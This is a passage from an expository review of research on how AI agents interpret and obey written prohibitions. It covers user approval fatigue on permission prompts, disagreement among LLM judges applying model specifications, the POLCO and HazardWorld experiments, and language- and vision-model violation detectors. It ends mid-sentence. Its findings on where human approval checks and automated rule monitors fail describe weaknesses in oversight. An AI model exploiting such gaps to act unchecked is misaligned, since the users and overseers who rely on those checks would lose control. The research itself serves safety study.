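Ren and colleagues also assume that the person answers correctly, which may be their weakest assumption. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the assistant's requests for permission. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Although Anthropic published these figures to justify asking less often, and the testers had none of their own files at stake, the results fit the common experience of clicking "OK" out of habit after many prompts.

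The same users rejected 39% of the plans the assistant showed them for approval. People may read one question about a whole job more carefully than a stream of questions about single commands. KnowNo's questions have a further advantage over permission requests, because a person choosing between the plastic bowl and the metal one can't just say yes by reflex.

### Do models read the same rule the same way?

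A designer might want to have a language model decide what the sentence means instead of asking the owner. How well this works depends partly on whether another model, or the same model asked again later, would interpret the sentence the same way.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested how five open models interpreted 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic published for its model Claude. Each model judged whether the replies in 1,000 real conversations with chatbots complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models split on more than half of the conversations. They split on more than 85% for the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". All five models leaned towards broad readings on average, but how strongly varied with the model and the rule. Replacing the model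 can therefore change what a prohibition covers even when its text stays the same.

Those models were fairly small, and only one in five had to dissent for a case to count as disagreement. Larger models also disagree. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge replies against OpenAI's published specification, a long document on how its models should behave. Any two of the judges agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. Clifford and colleagues (2026), cited in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026), found a similar 73% agreement among different models applying one set of principles.

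Agents also diverge when they act on a rule. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as a shop's customer service agent, working under Amazon's real return policy. It used 400 scenarios built around unclear clauses, such as one that accepts returns in "unused condition", with seven possible outcomes from a full refund to a denial. All four models reached the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios and four different outcomes in 13.3%. Repeated runs of a single model matched each other between 28.6% and 69.5% of the time, depending on the model. Some of this variation probably comes from the simulated customers, whose side of the conversation also changed from run to run. Two human annotators, who saw only the tasks and the policy, also disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible.

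Evidence is mixed on whether models read rules as people do. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that both the text and the purpose of a rule affect models' judgments of violations, much as they affect people's. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models with people on 138 items based on insurance contracts and concluded that large-scale pretraining does not prepare models to judge ordinary meaning. Both can be right, because a model can respond to the same considerations as people and still disagree with them about whether a particular object is an "accessory". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes the more basic objection that asking a model whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" assumes one correct answer, and that a confident reply hides people's disagreement.

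### Rewriting the sentence

He and colleagues also tested whether better wording reduces the disagreement. They had a language model revise the five rules with the most disagreement and kept the versions that produced the least. All the readings came from one model, Qwen2.5-32B, prompted with 12 different methods of interpretation borrowed from law. They measured disagreement as entropy, which is 0 when all 12 readings agree, about 0.41 when one differs, and 1 when they split evenly.

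| Original: a reply must... | Revised: a reply must... | Entropy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
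| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The drops are large, and they held on 5,000 conversations that weren't used in the rewriting. But they show one model becoming more consistent with itself, which is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate models would be. The first three revisions also turn a duty into a prohibition. A reply with a pasta recipe clearly doesn't promote torture, but it's unclear whether it discourages it, so part of the gain probably comes from the revised rules requiring less. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change of meaning in these five revisions, though He and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can change a rule's meaning.

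A lighter remedy was to tell all five models which method of interpretation to use, for example to read narrowly, without changing the rules. On the five rules tested, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no such instruction. In *DRIP-R*, giving the agent a fixed rule for each unclear clause raised its score for following the policy by 0.26 on a five-point scale. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that detailed rules increased agreement between most pairs of models, while adding the reasons behind a policy had little effect, so stating a purpose may not be an adequate substitute for stating a rule.

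Here is the folder sentence, rewritten to decide as many as possible of the nine cases in which its wording and the owner's wishes may part:

1. Do not delete, empty or overwrite any file outside this folder, and do not move one to the trash or into the folder.
2. A file is outside if its contents are stored outside, even if a link in the folder leads to it.
3. This applies to every script or program that you start.
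4. You may delete files that you created yourself during this job.
5. The rule ends when this job ends.
6. If you notice that another program is about to delete files outside the folder, tell me and do nothing else.
7. There are no other exceptions. If you think one is needed, ask me and wait.

Eight of the nine cases now have an answer. The full-disk case is still open because, under sentence 7, the agent must wait for the owner to decide whether the logs can be deleted.

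The six-word instruction is now seven sentences long, and the answers it gives are blunt. Sentence 1 stops the agent from moving a stray photo into the photo folder, which may be why the owner wanted help. It also stops the agent from saving a corrected document anywhere else. Allowing harmless overwriting would require an eighth sentence and a definition of "harmless". The exceptions also cause problems. If the owner adds notes to a list that the agent made an hour ago, sentence 4 still lets the agent delete the list. None of the seven sentences clearly covers a synchronised folder, where deleting a file also removes its copy from another computer.

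Longer rule sets can also contradict themselves. Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. The share of scenarios in which all five broke it was 0.7% where the models answered alike and 9.7% where they differed most. When the researchers read such cases, they found principles in direct conflict, so no reply could satisfy them all.

### Deciding cases instead of words

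An owner who can't foresee the effect of seven sentences can still say what should happen to the photos behind the link. Before the job starts, the owner would need only a few minutes to mark each of the nine folder cases as allowed or forbidden. The task is similar to a plan review, which people seem to read with some care.

Cases are also a good way to find out whether a rule is clear. Dong and colleagues measure ambiguity by having several readers apply a rule to a set of cases. If a share $\bar{x}$ of their verdicts on a case is "permitted", the disagreement is $4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})$, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 for an even split. The rule's score is the average over the cases. When language models replaced the human readers, their ranking of 20 university speech policies had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking. That is moderate, but asking a model directly how ambiguous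 each policy was did much worse. On a set of policies that the researchers built to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, the direct ratings ranked them nearly in reverse order.

A list of decided cases doesn't determine the next one. Someone has to judge whether the synchronised folder is more like the link or the clean-up script, and models can disagree about that too. The method works best for vague phrases. Few people could define "too close to the TV", but an owner can walk around the room, point to ten spots and say whether the robot may stand in each. The robot then has to guess only about the places in between.

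## Training an interpreter to mark forbidden places

An owner can mark a map by hand by walking around a room and pointing out where the robot may stand. Yang and colleagues trained a neural network to do the marking from a sentence instead. Their agent, POLCO, contains a constraint interpreter, a model that takes a prohibition and the agent's current observation and marks the cells that the prohibition rules out. The interpreter learns this grounding step from examples. Yang and colleagues knew of no dataset for testing agents that must obey written prohibitions, so they also built one, HazardWorld.

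### HazardWorld

The first of HazardWorld's two parts is a grid world of 13 by 13 cells, where the character sees only the 7 by 7 area around it. The map contains a ball, a box and a key, worth 1, 2 and 3 points, and patches of lava, water and grass. Each episode has one prohibition, which determines which terrain is dangerous and when. Each violation carries a penalty of 1.

The second part is a simulated robot that drives forward or turns among pillars, vases and moving cubes. At each step it receives 109 numbers, including its position, speed and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances. It earns 4 points for reaching a goal and receives a penalty of 1 for bumping into a forbidden object.

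The sentences came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They wrote 984 for the grid and 2,381 for the robot. As Yang and colleagues describe the procedure, each worker saw a picture of the environment and the bare facts of a rule, such as "Dangerous Block: lava" and "Number of Times: 5", and had to explain the rule to a friend. There were three kinds of rule:

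| Kind | Facts given to the worker | A sentence for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Budgetary | A terrain and how often the friend may step on it | "You can get in lava, but only once." |
| Relational | A terrain and the minimum distance to keep from it | "Water will hurt you if you are two steps or less from them." |
| Sequential | A trigger terrain and the terrain that it makes dangerous | "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass." |

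"Don't step on the lava" is a budgetary prohibition with a budget of zero.

Collecting sentences this way gives varied wordings of a small number of rules. The budgetary rules for the grid use three terrains and budgets from 0 to 5, so sentences of that kind express at most 18 different rules. The method also removes most of the doubt about what a sentence means, because the rule existed before the sentence and a student threw out answers that didn't clearly describe what to avoid, as well as nonsense like "asdf".

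A few confusing sentences got through anyway. One worker described a sequential rule as "Do not touch the water or water will become risky." In a sequential rule, touching the trigger makes a terrain dangerous, so the rule here presumably allows the first touch, but the worker's sentence forbids it. An interpreter trained on this sentence and rule learns to allow more than the sentence does.

Yang and colleagues set aside 20% of the sentences for testing. On the grid, the agent trained with 787 sentences on 10,000 random maps and was tested with the other 197 on 5,000 new maps. The robot trained with 1,905 sentences and was tested with 476. The test sentences are new wordings of rules that also occur in training. The rewards also change in testing. The key is now worth −3 points, so an agent that learned to fetch it has to learn to leave it alone, and the robot gets four additional goals.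 An agent can't pass by repeating safe routes from training, because it has to obey the prohibition while learning a different task.

### From a sentence to a mask

The interpreter first uses an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older type of neural network that processes text word by word, to condense the sentence into an embedding of five numbers. The program copies them into each of the 49 cells in view, next to three numbers that describe what the cell contains. A convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring cells, then turns this 7 × 7 × 8 block into the constraint mask $\hat{M}_C$, a 7 × 7 table with a 1 in each forbidden cell and a 0 in every other. The hat means that the mask is a prediction.

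A second LSTM receives only the sentence and predicts the budget $\hat{h}_C$, the number of times the agent may enter a forbidden cell. For "You can get in lava, but only once", the correct budget is 1. For sequential prohibitions, the interpreter uses another LSTM to store where the agent has been, so that the mask can change after the triggering event.

The agent also needs to know how much of the budget it has used. For this it has a second table, the budget mask $\hat{M}_B$. At step $t'$, every forbidden cell in view gets the value

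$$\sum_{t=0}^{t'} \hat{C}(s_t,a_t;x) - \hat{h}_C,$$

which is the number of violations so far minus the budget, and all other cells get 0. If the agent may enter lava once, the lava cells start at −1. They go to 0 after the first step on lava and to 1 after the second, when the agent has overspent.

The program adds one to its count whenever the agent moves onto a cell that the constraint mask marks. The agent can therefore track its budget without access to the true cost, but an error in the constraint mask makes the count wrong. When the agent has used exactly its budget, the difference in the formula is zero and the budget mask is blank everywhere, as if no hazard were in view. This is the case from the start with "Don't step on the lava", because its budget is zero, so the agent has to rely on the constraint mask to locate the lava.

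The policy network combines the three numbers for each cell with the two masks and the predicted budget, rounded down to a whole number, and outputs a probability for each of the four moves. It never receives the sentence, so a designer can retrain the policy for a new task without changing the interpreter.

The robot version is simpler than the grid version, even though its surroundings are more complicated. Its interpreter predicts which type of object the sentence is about, without drawing a map. The program then looks up a fixed code for that type and passes it to the policy network with the budget. The policy network has to connect "the dark blue circles" to particular lidar readings.

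### One sentence on a small grid

Take the sentence "Water will hurt you if you are two steps or less from them", and a view of 5 by 5 cells to keep the drawing small. There is one water tile, in the second row from the top and the fourth column from the left. If a step is one move up, down, left or right, the ideal mask is

$$\hat{M}_C = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1&1&1\\ 0&1&1&1&1\\ 0&0&1&1&1\\ 0&0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

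The mask for this prohibition marks eleven cells, only one of which contains water. Yang and colleagues say that a 1 in the mask marks a cell containing the hazard, but they also say that the mask represents the forbidden states. The two descriptions agree for "don't step on the lava" but not for this prohibition. The counting rule needs the second description, since an agent can break this prohibition without touching water.

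Suppose the agent is in the bottom row, fourth column, and the ball is in the top row, second column. The shortest routes take six moves, but they all cross the second row in column 2, 3 or 4, and those three cells are forbidden. The agent can obey only by going through the leftmost column, which takes eight moves. In Yang and colleagues' set-up, each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%, so the detour reduces the ball's value by about 2%, which is enough to make an agent without a constraint prefer a shorter route.

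The right budget is 0, because the sentence allows no close approaches. If the agent goes left twice and then up the second column, it enters one forbidden cell, in the second row. The count rises to 1, and the budget mask changes from 0 everywhere to 1 in the eleven marked cells. The next move takes the agent out of the forbidden area and onto the ball. It has broken the prohibition once, though it never came closer than two steps to the water.

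The real view moves with the agent, so a cell near its edge may be forbidden because of water just outside the view. The interpreter cannot detect that water.

### Training in two stages

The interpreter has to be trained before the policy can use it. In the first stage, an agent that moves at random wanders through the maps, which produces observations to pair with sentences. For each pair, the training program also has a target mask, with the correct label $y_{ij}$ (0 or 1) for the cell in row $i$ and column $j$. The network's output for the same cell is a probability $\hat{y}_{ij}$. Training adjusts the network to reduce the binary cross-entropy loss,

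$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta_1) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|M_C|}\sum_{i,j}\Big(y_{ij}\log \hat{y}_{ij} + (1-y_{ij})\log(1-\hat{y}_{ij})\Big)\right],$$

where $\Theta_1$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and $|M_C|$ is the number of cells. For a cell that really is forbidden, only the first term counts. A probability of 0.9 then adds 0.11 to the sum, and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30, so a confident mistake is expensive. The formula treats both kinds of mistake alike. Missing a lava cell adds exactly as much as raising a false alarm over a harmless one with the same confidence, although for an agent about to take a step the two mistakes are hardly equal.

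The budget has its own loss, the squared difference between the true and the predicted number:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(h_C(x) - \hat{h}_C(x)\big)^2\right].$$

A prediction of 3 for a true budget of 5 adds 4.

This first stage lasted 5,000 trajectories of up to 200 steps each. The random agent ignores all instructions, and its violations are part of the data. For the folder sentence, the equivalent would be a program that issues random file commands, so this stage would have to run on a simulated disk or a disposable copy.

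In the second stage, the interpreter stays fixed while the policy learns to collect rewards. The training algorithm alternates between improving the reward and projecting the policy back into the set of policies that meet the constraint. The cost now comes from the interpreter's mask instead of the true cost function. Yang and colleagues kept the stages separate because a policy that trains alongside an unfinished interpreter may adapt to wrong masks and budgets. They report seeing this in their experiments.

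For the main test, the policy trained further on the new rewards, again without the true costs and with the interpreter unchanged. The results therefore show how well an agent learns a new task under a sentence that is new to it, rather than how it behaves on its first attempt.

### Results

Yang and colleagues compared POLCO with three other agents. The most informative comparison is with Constraint Fusion, which also receives the sentence and the observation and trains with the same constrained algorithm. It merges the two inputs directly into an action, with no masks and no predicted budget in between. The second agent is Constraint Fusion trained for reward alone, and the third moves at random. The measure of disobedience is the excess over the budget,

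$$\Delta_C = \max(0,\ J_C(\pi) - h_C),$$

where $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost.

On the grid with changed rewards, POLCO had the lowest excess and the highest reward for all three kinds of prohibition. In most cases, Constraint Fusion with the constrained algorithm failed to learn the new task at all. With the robot, POLCO did better than the others in most cases, but under a budgetary prohibition with a budget of zero, the agent that ignored prohibitions earned the most reward while committing very many violations. The robot that acted randomly barely moved, so it earned little reward and committed few violations.

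Yang and colleagues claim up to 11 times the reward and up to 1.8 times fewer violations. Both figures are best cases, although the abstract omits the "up to" that the introduction attaches to the second. The ratio of 11 is also less impressive if the other agent earned almost nothing, as an agent that failed to learn the task probably would. The more useful finding is that, on the grid, an agent with an explicit mask consistently beat one of about the same size without it. Even this finding calls for some caution, because the results have no error bars and repeated training runs can differ a lot in reinforcement learning.

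POLCO's advantage over Constraint Fusion was smaller when the rewards were the same as in training. POLCO still had the lowest excess, but Constraint Fusion also stayed within the limit for relational prohibitions, though it earned rather little reward. So the masks seem to matter most when the task changes, as one would expect if Constraint Fusion had learned the prohibition and the route to the key as a single behavior.

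Masks also make it easy to combine prohibitions. If one sentence forbids lava and another forbids water, the program adds the two masks cell by cell, and the policy network gets a single table that marks both. Yang and colleagues tested this, without further training, on a policy that had trained with only one prohibition at a time. It again earned more reward and committed fewer violations than the comparison agents. Addition works because each prohibition only removes options. An exception, such as "you may cross the lava if the maze is on fire", would have to remove marks from the table, and adding another mask of ones and zeros can't do that.

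Yang and colleagues removed parts of the agent one at a time to see which ones matter. Without the constraint mask, the excess over the budget was 66.67% higher than for the full agent. The full agent's excess was close to zero, however, so the increase may still be small. The experiment covered only budgetary prohibitions, and it used the true masks and budgets instead of the interpreter's predictions to keep interpretation errors out of the comparison. It is therefore evidence that a policy benefits from a correct mask, but it does not measure how often the interpreter produces one, and Yang and colleagues give no separate figure for that.

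The measure $\Delta_C$ also shares a weakness with any budget on average cost, because runs under the limit can offset runs over it. If a prohibition allows five steps on lava, an agent that takes none in half its runs and ten in the other half has an excess of zero.

POLCO performed better than the competing methods, but Yang and colleagues describe HazardWorld as far from solved, especially where the observations are complex, the sentences are complicated, or the task needs planning or memory.

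### Who supplies the labels?

Later papers disagree about where the target masks in the first stage come from. Lou and colleagues write that the method "did not require ground-truth cost", though they also call it supervised. Wang, Fang and colleagues write in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* that the interpreter learns to identify the relevant objects "without explicit supervision". By contrast, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) object in *From Text to Trajectory* that somebody has to label the hazardous items in every observation.

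In the original paper, Yang and colleagues train the interpreter with supervision. They derive each target mask from the violations in the random agent's trajectories and the sentence's cost function $C$, and they take the true budget as given. Both losses compare a prediction with a correct answer. The agent does without the true cost only in the second stage and in testing, which is probably what Lou and colleagues had in mind. Yang and colleagues list training "without explicit labels" as future work.

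The interpreter needs labels, as Dong and colleagues say, but nobody had to produce them by hand. The simulator already stores the position of every lava tile, and each worker was shown a rule before writing a sentence about it, so a program can fill in the masks from the positions and the rules. Wang and colleagues' other criticism, that the method assumes structured language patterns, also fits the dataset poorly, since the workers worded their sentences however they liked. A fairer description is that the sentences varied freely in wording but covered a narrow range of meanings.

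With the interpreter, nobody has to write a cost function for each new sentence, but someone still has to write cost functions for the rules in the training set. This takes little work on the grid, and users can then phrase those rules however they like and change the agent's task without stating the rules in code.

The folder sentence would be harder to handle this way. The mask could cover files instead of grid cells, with a 1 for every file the agent must not delete. But the sentence allows the agent to read those files, so the mask would need a separate layer for each command. The training program would also need correct labels for thousands of simulated disks, and the designer would have to write the rule that produces them. If that rule checks only whether a path begins with the folder's name, it will label photos behind a link as inside the folder, and the interpreter will learn to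 do the same. The agent will then have learned the designer's reading of "outside", and the owner who later types the sentence will have no way to know which reading it uses.

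## Using pre-trained language and vision models to detect violations

POLCO's interpreter learned English from scratch, using only sentences that a program had paired with correctly labelled maps. A language model pre-trained on large amounts of ordinary text can already connect "lava" with "molten rock", and "steer clear of" with "avoid". Lou and colleagues built a violation detector from two such models, so that nobody has to label violations to train it.

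### Similarity as a sign of a breach

The detector works in four steps.

1. A chat model, GPT-3.5, condenses the prohibition into a short, plain sentence.
2. An encoder, a smaller language model that converts text into an embedding, turns the condensed sentence into a list of numbers $h_c$.
3. A program describes the agent's latest observation and action in words by filling in templates, and the same encoder turns the description into $h_o$.
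4. The detector compares the two embeddings and reports a violation if they are similar enough.

The comparison uses cosine similarity,

$$\cos(h_c,h_o) = \frac{h_c \cdot h_o}{\|h_c\|\,\|h_o\|},$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The predicted cost is

$$\hat{c} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(h_c,h_o) > T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

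Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the encoder gives (0.8, 0.6) for "avoid lava", (0.6, 0.8) for "the agent is standing on lava" and (−0.6, 0.8) for "the agent is standing on grass". Each vector has length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The cosine with "avoid lava" is 0.96 for the lava description and 0 for the grass description. With a threshold $T$ of 0.4, the detector reports a violation on lava and none on grass.

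Lou and colleagues set the threshold $T$ to 0.4 in a version of the HazardWorld grid and to 0.55 for a simulated robot. Neither value follows from the meaning of the sentences, so a designer who uses the method in a new environment has to find a new threshold, presumably by checking the detector on situations where the right answer is known. This would require a few of the labels the method was meant to avoid.

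The encoder also needs some adjustment. "Avoid the lava" and "avoid the water" are both short warnings about terrain, so an encoder trained on general text may well place them close together, although they forbid different tiles. Lou and colleagues therefore fine-tune it on pairs of condensed prohibitions with a contrastive loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{2}\Big(Y^i - \cos(h^i_{1},h^i_{2})\Big)^2.$$

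$Y^i$ is 1 if the two sentences in pair $i$ forbid the same thing and 0 if they don't. If two lava sentences have a cosine of 0.6, they add ½ × 0.4² = 0.08 to the sum. A lava sentence and a water sentence with the same cosine add ½ × 0.6² = 0.18, so training pushes them apart. Fine-tuning took ten rounds of 128 pairs. Somebody still has to know which sentences match, but that is much less work than labelling states and doesn't require running the agent. However, the training pairs contain only prohibitions, while the detector has to compare a prohibition with a description.

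It worked well anyway. On maps with randomly scattered lava, water and grass, the detector's predictions compared with the simulator's true costs as follows:

| Encoder | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With fine-tuning | 89.8% | 98.0% | 93.7% |
| Without fine-tuning | 87.4% | 86.6% | 87.0% |

Precision is the share of reported violations that are real, recall is the share of real violations that the detector reports, and F1 is a kind of average of the two that drops sharply if either is low. Fine-tuning cut missed violations from about 13 in 100 to 2 in 100. Roughly one report in ten was a false alarm both before and after fine-tuning.

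An agent trained on these predictions learned to avoid hazards about as well as agents trained on the true costs, and in some tasks it broke the prohibition less often. Lou and colleagues suggest that it learned to keep its distance from hazards because the detector gave false alarms near them.

### How much each model contributes

The experiment on the condensing step used a harder map, filled with lava except for one winding path. An agent told to avoid lava has to stay on the path, while one told to avoid water or grass can walk anywhere. The agent averaged 3.2 violations per episode with the condensing step and 6.8 without it, when the encoder worked directly on the original wording. The reward was about the same. People often put a prohibition inside a story or an explanation, and the extra words seem to move the embedding away from what is forbidden.

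Replacing the encoder with an LSTM, the older kind of network that POLCO used to process its sentences, ruined the detector, and training collapsed. But an agent that received the LSTM's embedding of the sentence together with the true costs did very well. The embedding is evidently enough for the policy to distinguish which of a few prohibitions is in force, but matching a prohibition to a description of events takes knowledge of language that the LSTM's training didn't provide.

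A simpler method is to give a chat model the prohibition and the description and ask whether the agent broke the rule. Lou and colleagues tried this on the lava path. With GPT-3.5, the agent earned the lowest reward and committed the most violations of all the versions. GPT-4 missed far fewer violations, and the agent gradually learned to earn high rewards, but it still did worse than with the similarity method. Both models are now several generations old, so this result is weak evidence of how a current model would answer the same question.

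The other reason for caution is the narrow range of prohibitions. Each environment had 20, worded much more freely than the structured sentences in Prakash and colleagues' work, but each sentence only named the kind of hazard to avoid, which on the grid means lava, water or grass. HazardWorld's original sentences also included budgets, distances and sequences. The high scores in the table are for identifying which of three terrains a sentence is about, a task that suits cosine similarity well.

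"Don't delete files outside this folder" would be a tougher test. The template program might write "the agent deletes notes.txt inside this folder" or "the agent deletes notes.txt outside this folder". Only the second describes a violation, but both share nearly all their content with the prohibition, so the threshold would have to fall between two similarity scores that are probably almost equal. Similarity measures whether a situation is relevant to a prohibition. For "don't step on the lava", being relevant is nearly the same as breaking the prohibition, provided the description mentions lava only when the character is standing on it. Negation is also likely to cause trouble, since "step on the lava" and "don't step on the lava" have the same topic.

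### Similarity multiplied by a verdict

Wang and colleagues separate relevance from violation. Their system, SMALL, is for several agents acting at once, each with its own observations. Like the earlier method, it condenses the prohibition, describes each agent's situation in words and compares embeddings. It also puts a direct question to a second language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which is small enough to run cheaply at every step: given this rule and this observation, has the agent violated the rule? The answer $v$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the predicted cost for agent $i$ at step $t$ is

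$$\hat{c}^i_t = v^i_t \cdot \max\big(0,\ \text{dist}(E_l,E^i_{o,t})\big).$$

$E_l$ is the embedding of the prohibition, and $E^i_{o,t}$ is the embedding of the description. Despite its name, "dist" increases with similarity. If an agent rolls past a hazard without touching it, the similarity might be 0.8, but the verdict should be 0, so the cost is 0. If the agent drives into the hazard, the verdict becomes 1 and the cost becomes 0.8.

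Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a false alarm from the small model does little harm when the situation has nothing to do with the rule. But if the small model misses a violation, the cost is zero however similar the texts are. A real violation described in unusual words also gets a lower cost than one described in familiar words. For a prohibition like the folder sentence, where the damage may be permanent, underestimating a violation is worse than raising a false alarm.

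Wang and colleagues also built a benchmark, LaMaSafe, with three kinds of surroundings:

- In the grid, two characters each look for a ball while avoiding whichever terrain the sentence forbids, and they also incur a cost for bumping into each other.
- In the goal task, simulated robots (a simple point robot, a car or a four-legged "ant") travel to targets among blue hazard circles and green vases. Coming within a metre of another robot counts as a collision.
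- On the highway, five learning cars share the road with five others. They earn reward for driving at 20 to 30 metres per second. Breaking the rule costs 1 and crashing costs 5.

Wang and colleagues take their highway rules from the UK Highway Code, using rules 264, 265, 267 and 268 one at a time. They give "keep left unless overtaking" as an example of such a rule. This is harder to check than "avoid the lava", because driving in the right-hand lane is a breach only if the car isn't overtaking, and no single object in view shows whether it is.

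Across the benchmark, agents trained with SMALL broke the rules much less often than the same agents without it. On the highway they gave up 10 to 15% of their reward in some cases. The detailed figures all come from one setting, two ant robots in the easiest version of the goal task, with three training runs for each version:

| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no cost signal | 12.5 | 22.4 |
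| SMALL | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| Random numbers in place of the prohibition's embedding | 13.9 | 34.5 |
| No fine-tuning of the encoder | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| No program to tidy the descriptions | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| No verdict $v$ in the formula | 5.1 | 4.8 |

SMALL cut the cost by about three quarters and lost little reward, but the baseline was weak. It received the prohibition's embedding as an input, but its training never penalised violations, so nothing trained it to use the embedding to avoid them. The comparison shows that a cost derived from language works much better than no cost. Wang and colleagues did not compare it with a correct hand-written cost function, as Lou and colleagues did for single agents.

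The version with random numbers tests whether SMALL's agents simply become more cautious under any sort of penalty. Its cost rose to 34.5, above even the baseline, so the content of the embedding mattered. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents can't reliably avoid violations without an embedding that reflects the sentence. They attribute the slightly higher reward to extra exploration, but this is a guess.

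Removing the verdict gave the lowest cost in the table but also the lowest reward. With similarity alone, every approach to a hazard incurs a cost, so the robots become too cautious to do their job. A designer who looked only at violations would pick this version. This fits the idea that similarity detects relevance, but a separate judgment is needed to detect a violation. However, Wang and colleagues also list a "w/o LLM" version, which they say relies only on the encoder. It earned a reward of 12.5 at a cost of 10.8. As described, the two versions should behave alike, and the paper doesn't explain why one is too cautious and the other fairly reckless.

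### The program that writes the descriptions

Both methods depend on a hand-written program that turns the state into sentences. For lava, this program has to find the character's position, look up the tile there and write "the agent is on lava". That is nearly everything a cost function for lava would do. The language models only have to detect that the user's sentence is about lava.

The describer is still useful, because a programmer writes it once for an environment and users can then state any number of prohibitions about the things it mentions. But they can't forbid anything it leaves out. If the templates cover lava, water and grass but not the companion who shares the maze, "don't bump into anyone" has nothing to match, and the detector will report no violations however many collisions occur. Lou and colleagues objected to hand-written cost functions because the designer has to know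 every harmful object beforehand, and the same objection applies to their describer.

Wang and colleagues call their describer hand-engineered and "brittle" to new sensors or changes in the observation format. Their table shows that when they skipped the tidying program and encoded the raw, wordier descriptions, the reward fell by about a third and the cost rose by about two thirds, with the same robots and the same prohibition.

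A describer can miss a violation of the folder sentence even though a delete command is already text. The command contains only a path, so a describer that copies it will miss the link to photos stored elsewhere, and no language model can recover the true location from that description.

### Looking at the picture instead

Some models can compare a sentence with an image directly, which would remove the need for a describer. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. Its image and text encoders produce embeddings in the same space, so the cosine between the embeddings of a camera frame and a caption measures how well the caption fits.

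Two papers from Iowa State University used CLIP to train simulated vehicles, and they come to opposite conclusions. In June, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, started from a real weakness of ordinary cost functions. A simulator usually reports a cost only when the car hits something, so the car gets no direct warning on the way to the barrier. A picture might contain that warning. They therefore scored each frame against four captions describing danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". With $h_I$ for the frame's embedding and $h_n$ for that of caption $n$, the danger score is

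$$c_{\text{vlm}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{\cos(h_I,h_n)+1}{2},$$

which lies between 0 and 1. Another four captions describe good driving, and their score is worked out in the same way.

The good-driving score adds a small bonus to the reward, while the danger score affects the penalty for collisions, $\lambda$. Training raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is over the budget and lowers it while the cost is under. Tetteh and Fleming added a term that raises $\lambda$ further when the average danger score is high. They argued that if the score rises before collisions, the penalty will rise early too, making training "anticipatory" instead of reactive.

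CLIP supplements the true cost here, whereas the systems for grids and robots above replace it. The simulator still reports every collision, and the budget still applies to those reports. The researchers also wrote the captions, which are used four at a time, and no user states a prohibition. So even a complete success would have shown only that a vision model can supplement a cost function, not that it can turn a user's sentence into one.

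Tetteh and Fleming offered four pieces of evidence in June. In a plot of one run on a simulated race track, the danger score climbs several steps before the collision cost appears. The fine $\lambda$ seemed to grow faster with the extra term than without it. On the hardest version of the track, their full system had an average cost of 22.5 against a budget of 25 and kept what they called substantive reward. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the share of catastrophic episodes (those with more than four times the budgeted cost) fell from 41% to 26% at medium difficulty. They reported no clear benefit from the system at the easy and hard levels.

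### The September tests

Three months later, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested the same system much more strictly, without citing the earlier paper. This time they measured the warning directly. They recorded 180 episodes on the race track with each of two trained agents. For every step when the car was touching nothing, they noted whether it hit something within the next 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps (40 steps are 1.6 seconds).

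Tetteh and Fleming then calculated the AUC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen step shortly before a contact has a higher danger score than a randomly chosen other step, so 0.5 is no better than chance. They computed 96 AUCs, covering both agents, all six time spans and several versions of the CLIP scores. All were below 0.5, ranging from 0.149 to 0.497. The danger score was on average slightly lower before a contact. The number of steps since the start of the episode predicted contact better, with AUCs from 0.512 to 0.614.

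The danger score also hardly varied. Over about 180,000 steps it averaged 0.626 with a standard deviation of 0.0065, so CLIP gave nearly the same score to an open track as to one with a barrier in the way.

The route from the score to the fine turned out to be blocked as well. After each round of training, the program computes

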